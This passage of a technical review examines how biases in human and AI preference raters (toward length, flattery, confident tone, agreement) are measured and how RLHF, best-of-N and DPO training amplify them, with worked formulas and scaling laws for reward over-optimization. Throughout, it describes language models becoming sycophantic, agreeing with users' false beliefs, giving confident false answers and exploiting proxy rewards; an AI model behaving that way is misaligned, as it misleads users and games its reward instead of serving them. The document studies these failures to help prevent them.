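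| Matching beliefs or confident tone, other features equal | Up to 56% | Up to 0.24 | People, HH-RLHF | Sharma and colleagues |
| Very positive over neutral tone | 64% | 0.58 | People, Arena | Arena |
| Added flattery, content kept the same | 75–85% | 1.1–1.7 | AI judges, rewritten answers | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| Added flattery, content kept the same | About 50% | About 0 | People, rewritten answers | Bharadwaj and colleagues |

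The last two rows suggest that replacing human raters with AI judges can make a bias worse. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) also found that AI judges prioritized style over factual accuracy and safety. In *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025), answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities significantly improved the AI judges' evaluations, but not the crowdworkers'.

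### Regressing choices on answer features

The most common method is to predict raters' choices from the features of the two answers. Sharma and colleagues asked GPT-4 which answer in each pair was more truthful, more polite, more assertive and so on. Each feature φ was +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were equal. The team then fitted

P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

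This is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of features in place of the reward gap. Each coefficient α is therefore the reward that a feature appears to add.

If A matches the user's beliefs better and the answers are otherwise equal, the formula reduces to σ(α). A six-point effect means A wins 56% of the time, so α = log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. The same coefficient changes the win probability less when one answer is already the clear favourite, raising a 73% chance to 78% and a 90% chance to 92%. Training responds to the reward gap rather than the win probability, so at β = 0.1 even a gap of 0.24 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 11.

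The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs remained one of the strongest features when the team left out parts of the data or other features. The team used a prior that pulls every coefficient towards zero, so the true associations may be slightly stronger than reported. With 15,000 pairs, the prior would lower an isolated coefficient by about 0.03 if every pair differed on that feature, or by 0.05 if half did.

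Errors in labelling the features also distort the estimates. If GPT-4 mislabelled which answer was more agreeable in a random 8% of pairs, the measured gap would shrink by 16%. If its mistakes were correlated with the raters' choices, perhaps because it also saw the longer answer as more truthful, the regression could attribute part of the effect of length to truthfulness.

Chatbot Arena's regression gives each language model its own coefficient and adds coefficients for style. Li and colleagues measure the difference in length between two answers as a fraction of their combined length, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Controlling for style lowered GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini in the rankings and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The model coefficients account for one model being better than another on average, but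 not for a model writing longer answers when it has more information to give.

Scale's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking that also controls for loading time, since users may prefer whichever answer appears sooner.

### Changing one feature at a time

A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems by showing raters two versions of the same answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite an answer to add a feature, such as padding, jargon or flattery, and then rewrite the result to remove it. Raters compared the two rewritten versions, so any quirks that rewriting introduced should have appeared in both.

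Models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, and reward models favoured lists about as often as people did. The 89.5% rate is far above the 65.5% in the Skywork data, where answers also differed in other ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable to raters. An effect measured in isolation may therefore be a poor guide to how much the feature influences ordinary preference labels.

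The study may have underestimated raters' bias toward flattery. One of the rewritten answers told the user "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", which is much cruder than quietly accepting a mistaken premise. People who show no preference for obvious flattery may still favour subtler agreement. Human raters also had to justify each choice, which may have made them more careful than ordinary annotators.

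The human part of the experiment used only 100 pairs per feature, each decided by a majority vote of three people. A win rate near 50% therefore has a 95% margin of error of about ten points, too wide to rule out a bias as large as the one in HH-RLHF. With one judgement per pair, a team would need about 540 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 56%.

Rater bias can also be measured by comparing answers whose correctness is known. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and tested whether raters preferred an answer that agreed with the user or one that corrected the mistake. The reward model for Claude 2, trained on both human and AI judgements, scored the false answer higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the false answer, though the false answer still won 45%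 of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Much of the 95% may therefore reflect a bias toward detail more than a bias toward agreement.

Human raters also preferred the explained correction overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers made the test deliberately difficult by using best-of-N sampling with N = 4,096 to find persuasive false answers and by not letting raters look anything up. The result shows that people can prefer convincing falsehoods, but not how often they do so in ordinary preference data.

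### Modelling each rater

If several people label the same pairs, a team can also estimate how reliable each person is. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each pair has a true label: A is better, B is better, or they tie. For each rater, they estimate a table of how often that person gives each label when each of the three is true. The method alternates between two steps:

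1. Use the current tables to calculate how likely each true label is for every pair.
2. Use those probabilities to update each rater's table.

Suppose two raters who are each right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 80% of the time chooses B. If we ignore ties and start from even odds, the odds in favour of A are (0.6/0.4)² × (0.2/0.8), or 0.56. The method therefore gives A only a 36% chance of being better, even though A won the vote.

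The 227 raters in the MultiPref dataset had an average reliability of 0.646, compared with 0.333 for random choice among three labels. The method classified 29% of pairs as ties, while simple voting classified 12% as ties. Most raters with very low scores had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, deals with small samples by moving each rater's estimate towards the group average. The rater's own data receive the weight

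τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² measures how much raters really differ and V is the uncertainty in that rater's estimate. When the two are equal, the estimate moves halfway to the average. Raj used this to learn how 1,394 PRISM participants used a 0–100 rating scale, and the typical prediction error fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Of six demographic traits, only gender had a detectable link to these habits, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in how high a person's ratings started. Balancing the demographics of a rater pool would therefore do little to correct for differences in how people use the scale.

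The correction did not improve predictions of which answer a person would prefer. Accuracy stayed at 68.3%, because raising or stretching all of someone's ratings leaves their order unchanged. Harsh and generous raters are a much bigger problem for numerical ratings than for pairwise choices.

Neither method directly measures a preference for long answers. Huang and colleagues' tables record whether a rater chose A or B, so they could reveal whether the rater tends to pick the first answer. A preference for long answers would appear only as lower reliability, and only if other raters did not share it. If four out of five raters consistently favour longer but worse answers, the method will tend to rate those four as reliable and the fifth as unreliable.

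### What preference data cannot reveal

A rater who likes length for its own sake can make exactly the same choices as one who likes the information that longer answers contain. Suppose each unit of extra length adds κ to an answer's real quality, and raters add a further λ because they like length. Their choices then follow

P(A beats B) = σ((κ + λ) × length difference + other differences)

The data determine only the sum κ + λ, so a coefficient of 0.3 could be all bias, all useful information, or any mixture, however many labels a team collects. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own rankings. For example, a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better. Length also tends to correlate with agreement and expressed confidence, so a regression that omits one of these can attribute its effect to another.

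Separating κ from λ requires information about quality from outside the preference data. Padding an answer with empty phrases isolates a preference for length, but the extra length in real answers is seldom only padding. A preference for agreement with the user is easier to study because researchers can check whether the user was right, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did by grading the validity of users' claims. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

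| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement was reasonable, because it was strongest when the user was right. On Chatbot Arena, people favoured agreement even more when a moral claim was wrong. The overall figure would therefore overstate the problem in HH-RLHF and hide the worst of it in Chatbot Arena. Some of the study's smaller categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, which would give a standard error of almost eight points, so individual entries deserve some caution.

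The overall figures differ by more than chance would explain, since each has a standard error of about 0.6 points and HH-RLHF and Community Alignment are nine points apart. The datasets contain different prompts and answers, and their raters had different roles. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the prompts, Chatbot Arena's voters were real users, and Community Alignment was designed to capture diverse values. The effect of a topic's importance also varied by dataset, as moving from low-stakes to high-stakes claims raised the agreement gap from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Chatbot Arena but lowered it from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

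A team therefore can't safely use a bias estimate from another dataset. Outsiders often have no alternative because, according to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

An average can also hide differences between raters. If 60% of choices favour the longer answer, every rater might slightly prefer longer answers, or 60% of raters might always choose the longer answer and the rest never do. With one label from each person, the two cases produce identical data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of preferences among raters, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Such a ranking contains several comparisons by the same person, which can show whether that person's choices follow a pattern.

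A bias is especially easy to miss when it affects few labels. *From Lists to Emojis* (2025) found that biasing less than 1% of the training data could give a reward model a significant formatting bias. If 1% of labels always favour lists and the rest are evenly split, lists win only 50.5% of the time overall, which is hard to distinguish from chance even with 10,000 pairs.

### A hypothesis about raters under stress

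Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under stress, perhaps after reading about abuse or self-harm, come to prefer answers that validate the user's feelings immediately and delay any advice. This shift could escape ordinary quality checks. If it affected a whole workforce, the raters would still agree with one another, and a reward model trained on their choices would still do well on held-out choices from the same people.

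Nobody has shown that this happens. Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and it is unclear how often preference raters work under similar conditions. The proposal makes five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing material. Testing this requires records that only AI companies and their contractors hold. Outsiders could test some of the others, such as the prediction that trained models become more validating mainly when a user is distressed, with little change on neutral questions.

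The planned pilot would use 200 prompts: 100 about trauma or loneliness, 50 neutral, and 50 on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. Three versions of the open model Tulu 3 8B, saved after successive stages of training, would each answer every prompt five times. Researchers would measure features such as how early an answer validates the user and how much validation it gives before suggesting what to do. They would check whether the effect of a user's distress on these features differs between versions by more than 0.3 standard deviations.

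Even a positive result would only show that the measurements can detect such differences. The versions also differ in their training data and methods. GPT-4o rated the newly generated comparisons in Tulu 3's DPO stage, so any change at that stage could come from an AI judge. A controlled study could compare raters' choices under neutral and stressful conditions, although Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say it would need ethical review because it could retraumatise participants.

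## How does a bias grow as training gets stronger?

Training multiplies the odds of the kind of answer the reward model favours by a factor that grows exponentially with the tilt, t. Shapira and colleagues work out the effect on sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief the user has stated or implied. They start with how a given reward changes the model, then trace the reward back to the raters' choices. Their formulas appear here in terms of t.

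### How much the behaviour changes

Let g(y) be 1 if answer y agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. In the exact solution, the average of g after training is the reference model's average of g × exp(t × r), divided by Z, the reference model's average of exp(t × r). Subtracting the average before training gives Theorem 1:

change in average g = Cov(g, exp(t × r)) / Z

The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger values of exp(t × r) than correcting ones, and negative if the values tend to be smaller. It depends only on the reference model's answers and their scores, so a team can estimate the effect of training before starting a run. The theorem also holds for other measures of behaviour, such as an answer's length, as long as the measure has an upper and a lower limit.

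For a yes-or-no behaviour, the formula becomes simpler. Let p be the share of the reference model's answers that agree, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(t × r) among agreeing and correcting answers. Then

change in share = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

This is the same as multiplying the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀.

Suppose 30% of the reference model's answers agree with a false belief, and the reward model gives every agreeing answer 0.5 and every correcting answer 0. At a tilt of 1, m₁ is exp(0.5), or 1.65, m₀ is 1, and Z is 1.19. The change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.65 / 1.19, or about 0.11, so agreement rises from 30% to 41%. The table shows the results at other tilts, and the results if agreeing answers score 0.5 less than correcting ones.

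| KL coefficient β | Tilt t | Agreement if it scores 0.5 more | Agreement if it scores 0.5 less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 41% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 54% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 76% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 98% | 0.3% |

A gap of 0.5 means raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. Even a gap of 0.1, where they choose it 52.5% of the time, would raise agreement from 30% to 54% at β = 0.1.

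As in the GPT-4o example, a larger KL coefficient shrinks the change in both columns without reversing it. If the reward favours correction, weaker training therefore produces less improvement. Shapira and colleagues derive an adjustment to the reward that stops agreement from rising.

### Weak training follows the average reward

At small tilts, exp(t × r) is close to 1 + t × r, and the change is approximately

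t × p × (1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers)

In the example, this is 0.105 per unit of tilt. At that rate, agreement would be 40.5% at a tilt of 1, close to the exact 41.4%, and 72% at a tilt of 4, where the exact figure is 76%. At a tilt of 10, it would be 135%, which is impossible.

Theorem 2 applies this to a whole set of prompts. If the covariance between agreement and reward is positive on average across the prompts, agreement rises at every tilt up to some limit, which the theorem does not specify. Beyond that limit, the average rewards may no longer predict whether agreement rises or falls.

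The same rule describes growth later in training. At any tilt, agreement grows at a rate equal to the covariance between agreement and reward among the model's answers at that tilt. In the example, this rate is 0.5 × p × (1 − p), where p is the current share of agreeing answers. Growth is therefore fastest when half the answers agree, and slows as agreement approaches 100%.

### Rare high rewards can reverse the direction

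Real rewards vary within each group of answers. The exact solution weights answers exponentially by score, so a few answers with very high scores can outweigh all the others when training is strong. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can reverse the direction of the change.

Suppose agreeing answers still score 0.5, while 2% of correcting answers are good enough to score 3 and the rest score 0. Agreeing answers still have the higher average reward, 0.5 compared with 0.06. The second column below shows how agreement changes as training gets stronger. The third column shows the opposite case, where correcting answers score 0.5, 2% of agreeing answers score 3 and the rest score 0.

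| Tilt t | Agreement with rare excellent corrections | Agreement with rare high-scoring flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 2 | 11% | 59% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 99.5% |

The case in the third column is more dangerous because a team that tested a tilt of 1 would see sycophancy fall and might train harder, which would make most answers sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues plotted the rewards of 128 answers to each of three randomly chosen prompts, and the distributions were skewed to different degrees. Predicting the effect of strong training from average scores alone is therefore risky.

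Best-of-N follows a similar rule. With u again standing for the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, Theorem 3 states that

change in average g = N × Cov(g, u^(N−1))

This describes the selected answers exactly if there are no ties, whereas Theorem 1 holds only for the exact solution. If every agreeing answer scores higher than every correcting one, best-of-N returns a correction only when all N samples are corrections. If each sample has a 30% chance of agreeing, the selected answer agrees 51% of the time at N = 2 and 76% at N = 4, whether the reward gap is 0.5 or 0.05.

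Rare high-scoring responses affect best-of-N only when they appear among the N samples. With the rare excellent corrections described above, agreement would rise to 72% at N = 4 and 80% at N = 16, then fall to 3% at N = 256. A best-of-N test with few samples can therefore miss a reversal that strong training would produce.

### A reference model that rarely agrees

The factor p × (1 − p) is small when the reference model almost always behaves the same way. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes will show almost no amplification. If 1% of answers agree at the start, the 0.5 reward gap raises agreement to 1.6% at a tilt of 1 and 6.9% at a tilt of 4.

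This protection has a limit, because the odds still grow exponentially. At a tilt of 10, agreement would rise from 1% to 60%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that only a starting probability of exactly zero is safe at every tilt. Training also cannot produce a correction to which the reference model assigns zero probability. The paper also shows that replacing KL divergence with other measures of the same type does not remove this effect.

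### From the raters' choices to the reward gap

To connect the reward gap to the raters, Shapira and colleagues consider "mixed pairs", in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the log odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. The mixed-pair bias statistic, B, is the average of these log odds:

B = average of log( P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins) )

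The average covers agreeing and correcting answers sampled from the reference model. If raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time in every mixed pair, B is 0.5.

Theorem 4 states that, if a Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, the average reward gap is positive if and only if B is positive. In the proof, the best reward model with unlimited data matches every choice probability, so the reward gap in each pair equals the log odds in that pair. Averaging both over mixed pairs shows that the average reward gap equals B.

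This bias differs from favouring one side of a debate. B can be positive for users with opposite views on the same question, because raters may reward agreement with either view. Balancing a dataset between the two sides would therefore not remove the bias.

B can also be negative when agreement wins most mixed pairs, or positive when it loses most of them. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are polite and plausible and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed pairs, but B is −0.09 because the near-certain losses count for more in log odds. The approximation for weak training then predicts that agreement will fall.

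In this example, agreement falls at very small tilts but rises at any tilt above about 0.1. Training soon makes the absurd answers so rare that they no longer matter, while the plausible agreeing answers become more common because they score higher. A tilt of 1 raises agreement from 30% to 37%. A team that measured only B would wrongly expect sycophancy to fall at nearly any practical KL coefficient.

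The theorem also assumes that raters' choices fit a single scale of rewards, which is not always true. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers in which b usually beats d, d usually beats c, and c usually beats b, so no set of scores can reproduce all three results. In that example, B is 0.32, but the average reward gap is −0.07.

Theorem 5 limits how far apart the two can be. If all the choice probabilities, both actual and fitted, lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's average error on mixed pairs is ε, then

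average reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ × (1 − δ))

If the probabilities are between 10% and 90% and the average error is three percentage points, the last term is 0.33. Then B = 0.5 would guarantee a positive reward gap, but B = 0.3 would not.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that B may be larger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since a user who holds a false belief may prefer to see it confirmed. This would fit the strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own prompts, but other features of that dataset could also explain the preference.

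### Tests with real reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from an earlier sycophancy test. In some prompts the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure, and in others the user challenges the model's previous answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to correct any mistake. Three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

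The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better in this respect.

These figures may not measure a preference for agreement alone. The instructions could also have changed the answers' style, and the researchers did not control for length or how positive the answers sounded. Some of the prompts also don't involve a false belief, so a higher score for agreement is not a fault in those cases. One example in the paper is a question about a favourite colour, and in one of the listed templates the user suggests the correct answer.

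The researchers then tested whether the sign of the reward gap predicts the effect of stronger selection. They divided the prompts by sign and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N increased, agreement rose on the prompts with positive gaps and fell on those with negative gaps, as the theory predicts. The same reward model measured the gaps and selected the answers, so the result mainly shows that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's.

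They also compared this second model with a PPO-trained version and found that the PPO version was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This is only one pair of models, but the result is puzzling because the reward models favoured correction on most prompts.

A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose agreement starts at 30% on every prompt, and the reward gap is +0.5 on 35% of prompts and −0.5 on the rest. Average agreement falls to 28% at tilts of 1 and 2, returns to 30% at a tilt of 4, and reaches 35% at a tilt of 10. Weak training lowers average agreement because the average gap is negative. Strong training pushes the model towards always agreeing or always correcting on each prompt, so average agreement approaches the share of prompts with positive gaps. In this example, a moderate KL coefficient gives less sycophancy than either no training or strong training.

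Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of the reward more directly by changing it. They had an AI judge score answers by rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and social harmony, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on each version. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the rubrics that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with the rubrics that suppressed them. The researchers had chosen values likely to reward agreement, whereas randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

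### How much sycophancy comes from earlier training

Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families, SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Its three benchmarks measured whether models abandon correct answers when challenged, agree with users' opinions, and protect users' self-image when giving advice. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In the other five, sycophancy fell or stayed the same.

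Most of the sycophancy was already present after fine-tuning on examples of good answers. At that stage, the models agreed with users 80 to 92% of the time on the opinion benchmark, which left little room for an increase and may partly explain why preference training added so little. But this cannot explain the results on challenged answers, where the models started at 51 to 60%, close to where a reward gap has the greatest effect. Preference training lowered sycophancy there by five to six points for SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, and raised it by three points for Olmo 3. Both results are consistent with the theory, because the direction of the change depends on the reward gap in each dataset.

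When the reference model is already sycophantic, the KL penalty also helps preserve that behaviour. If 80% of the model's answers agree with false beliefs and the reward favours correction by 0.5, training lowers agreement to 71% at a tilt of 1 and to 35% at a tilt of 4. A developer who chose weak training as a precaution would keep most of the original sycophancy.

### The KL coefficient and confident false answers

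Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, varied the KL coefficient directly and measured a different fault, confident false answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on 3,000 preference pairs, then asked it 22,267 factual questions. They counted a false answer as confident if the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for its tokens was at least 95%, whether or not the answer sounded confident.

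| Training | KL coefficient β | Confident false answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 1,615 | 47.8% |
| One pass through the data | 0.20 | 1,595 | 47.4% |
| One pass | 0.10 | 1,630 | 47.2% |
| One pass | 0.05 | 1,701 | 46.8% |
| Eight passes | 0.10 | 2,409 | 43.8% |
| Ten passes | 0.10 | 2,137 | 42.9% |
| One pass, HH-RLHF data | 0.10 | 1,718 | 47.5% |

Reducing β from 0.20 to 0.05 made the tilt four times as large but added only 106 confident false answers, an increase of 7%. The count at β = 0.20 is 20 below the starting value, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper gives both 1,630 and 1,641 for what appears to be the same setting at β = 0.10.

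The gap between the scores of the model's top two choices for the first token shows a clearer trend. It averaged 3.61 before DPO and rose to 3.79, 3.90 and 4.07 as the KL coefficient β fell. The model's probabilities therefore became more concentrated even at the weakest training setting, which suggests that a higher β reduced the drift without reversing it.

The number of passes mattered much more than the KL coefficient. Going from one pass to eight at β = 0.10 added 779 confident false answers, while halving β added 71. This fits the earlier point about DPO on pairs with a single label. Switching the dataset from UltraFeedback, which the other runs used, to HH-RLHF added 88 confident false answers, slightly more than halving β did.

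It is not clear how much of this increase comes from rater bias. Huang, Li and colleagues attribute it partly to people's preference for assertive answers, but they did not measure this preference in their data. Training also makes models more confident when they are right. In the Tülu 3 family, the share of questions with confident correct answers rose from 6% in the original model to 25% after all three stages of training. The share with confident false answers rose from 0.3% to 1.2% after fine-tuning, 2.8% after DPO and 3.8% after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The last increase cannot come from raters' preferences, because a program checked the answers.

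The researchers also tried a version of DPO in which a preference pair stops affecting the model once the model separates the two answers by a set amount, which is lower for prompts on which the reference model was uncertain. With this change, the number of confident false answers was almost the same for all three KL coefficients, between 1,591 and 1,599. After eight passes the count was 1,559, compared with 2,409 for ordinary DPO, and accuracy stayed at 47.6%.

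## Where does more training start to make the model worse?

Preference training improves a model up to a point, then makes it worse. Researchers have measured where this happens and fitted short formulas to the results. But most of these experiments measure quality with another learned model, so they can miss harm from rater bias.

### A reward model in place of human raters

Finding the peak means scoring many thousands of answers at every level of training, which would cost too much with human raters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a large reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as true quality. Their experiment had four steps:

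1. A language model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote pairs of answers to ordinary instructions.
2. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the answer it scored higher.
3. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labelled pairs. Their scores are the proxy rewards.
4. The team optimised the language model against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-N, and recorded both rewards as the KL divergence grew.

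The gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this imitates reality, where human preferences are too complex for any reward model to capture fully.

Averaged over many questions, the gold reward rose smoothly to a peak and then fell as N increased, but results for single questions were erratic. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With N = 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. At N = 30,000, the gold reward was back up to 0.55.

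### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote their formulas in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold reward over the starting model was close to

best-of-N: d × (a − c × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − c × log d)

The constant a sets how quickly quality rises, and c sets how strongly the proxy's errors count against it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. At the peak, the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-N, this gives

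a − 2c × d = 0, so d = a/(2c)

and the gain at the peak is a²/(4c). For reinforcement learning, it gives

a − c × log d − c = 0, so d = exp(a/c − 1)

and the gain at the peak is c × d. The table uses illustrative constants: a = 1 for both methods, with c = 0.25 for best-of-N and c = 0.5 for reinforcement learning. Gains are in standard deviations of the gold reward.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain, best-of-N | Gain, reinforcement learning |
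|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 (peak) | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 0.87 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 1.23 |
| 25 | 5 | −1.25 | 0.98 |

The best-of-N peak at 4 nats corresponds to about 150 samples. Losing the whole gain would take 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. The compute required usually limits best-of-N before that point, but reinforcement learning has no such natural limit.

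The formulas also show how much of the best gain is lost by missing the peak, and this fraction doesn't depend on the constants. A reinforcement learning run that stops at half the peak's d keeps 85% of the best gain, while one that continues to twice the peak's d keeps 61%. For best-of-N, the figures are 75% and zero. A team that is unsure where the peak lies therefore risks losing less by stopping too early than by going too far.

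The team chose the best-of-N formula based on results up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then used it to predict the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats) before running that test. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start of training, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different kinds of error. If the proxy were the sum of the gold reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy would be a gain in the gold reward. Such noise makes quality rise more slowly, which lowers a, but it never makes quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model could keep rewarding length after extra length had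 stopped helping.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller c, so quality peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, one value of a fit all reward model sizes, while c fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For best-of-N, a also changed with size.

Small changes in c have a large effect in reinforcement learning because c appears inside an exponential. In the example, lowering c from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the best gain from 1.36 to 1.79. If the true value is 0.5, a team that underestimates c by 20% would set a KL budget nearly three times the right size, and a team that overestimates it by 20% would set one about half the right size.

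More preference data also raised the gold reward, though a and c followed no clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going over the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, but using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially.

Starting from a better language model did not allow a larger KL budget. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both performed best at almost the same KL divergence. The team compared only these two sizes.

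Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same quality, so a peak measured with one method cannot be used to set the KL budget for the other. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d, its square root, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Under the fitted formula, a run twice as long as the best one would gain about 39% less.

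New labels during training could move the peak further out. Suppose a team trains in k rounds, collecting fresh comparisons and fitting a new reward model each time, and each round covers a distance of d/k. If a and c stay the same in every round, the total gain is

d × (a − c × log d + c × log k)

and the peak moves to k times its original d. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

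### Whether a KL penalty raises the curve

Gao and colleagues turned the KL penalty off in most of their runs. When they varied its coefficient β, a larger penalty gave a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but no measurable improvement in gold reward. The larger penalty made the run settle at a lower divergence, much as stopping earlier would have done. They warn that these results could be sensitive to other training settings.

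Lambert takes the opposite view, that a larger penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL divergence but may require more training steps. Some results in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* support this. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on general instructions and tuned each method separately, with early stopping. The model's answers beat reference answers 52.8% of the time with a KL penalty and 44.2% without one. If the penalty only had the same effect as early stopping, it should have made little difference to runs that already stopped early. But the researchers used the win rate during training to decide when to stop, and may have missed the true peak.

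Periodically resetting the reference model, described earlier, can also raise the gold reward at a given KL divergence. When the same researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to write summaries, no fixed KL coefficient matched the gold reward from resets at the same divergence. The win rate was 62.2% with the best fixed penalty and 78.1% with resets. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the win rates were almost equal, at 82.5% and 82.0%.

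KL divergence may be the wrong distance to control, because a model can move far from its starting point and still write answers like those in the reward model's training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested a method that keeps the language model's answers similar to that data. The method avoided over-optimization even at large KL divergences. With ordinary KL penalties, gold reward rose consistently only while the model stayed close to its starting point.

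Neither kind of limit corrects a reward that is wrong on familiar answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that maximising an imperfect reward within a smaller KL budget still means maximising the wrong objective. Rater bias causes this kind of error because it affects the answers the reward model was trained on.

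### DPO has a peak too

DPO over-optimizes in much the same way, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) covers DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers, and SLiC stops widening the gap once it is large enough. The team used each method, with seven KL coefficients, to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

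With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. At the same KL coefficient, the smallest model drifted much further than the larger ones and began to get worse almost immediately. The largest model was more resistant to this decline, and with IPO it got little or no worse.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with wide KL budgets, quality peaked after about a quarter of one pass through the data, then fell as the divergence kept rising. Even one full pass was therefore too much training for these models. The decline would not have been visible in the training loss or the model's accuracy on preference pairs, as both had little relation to the win rate.

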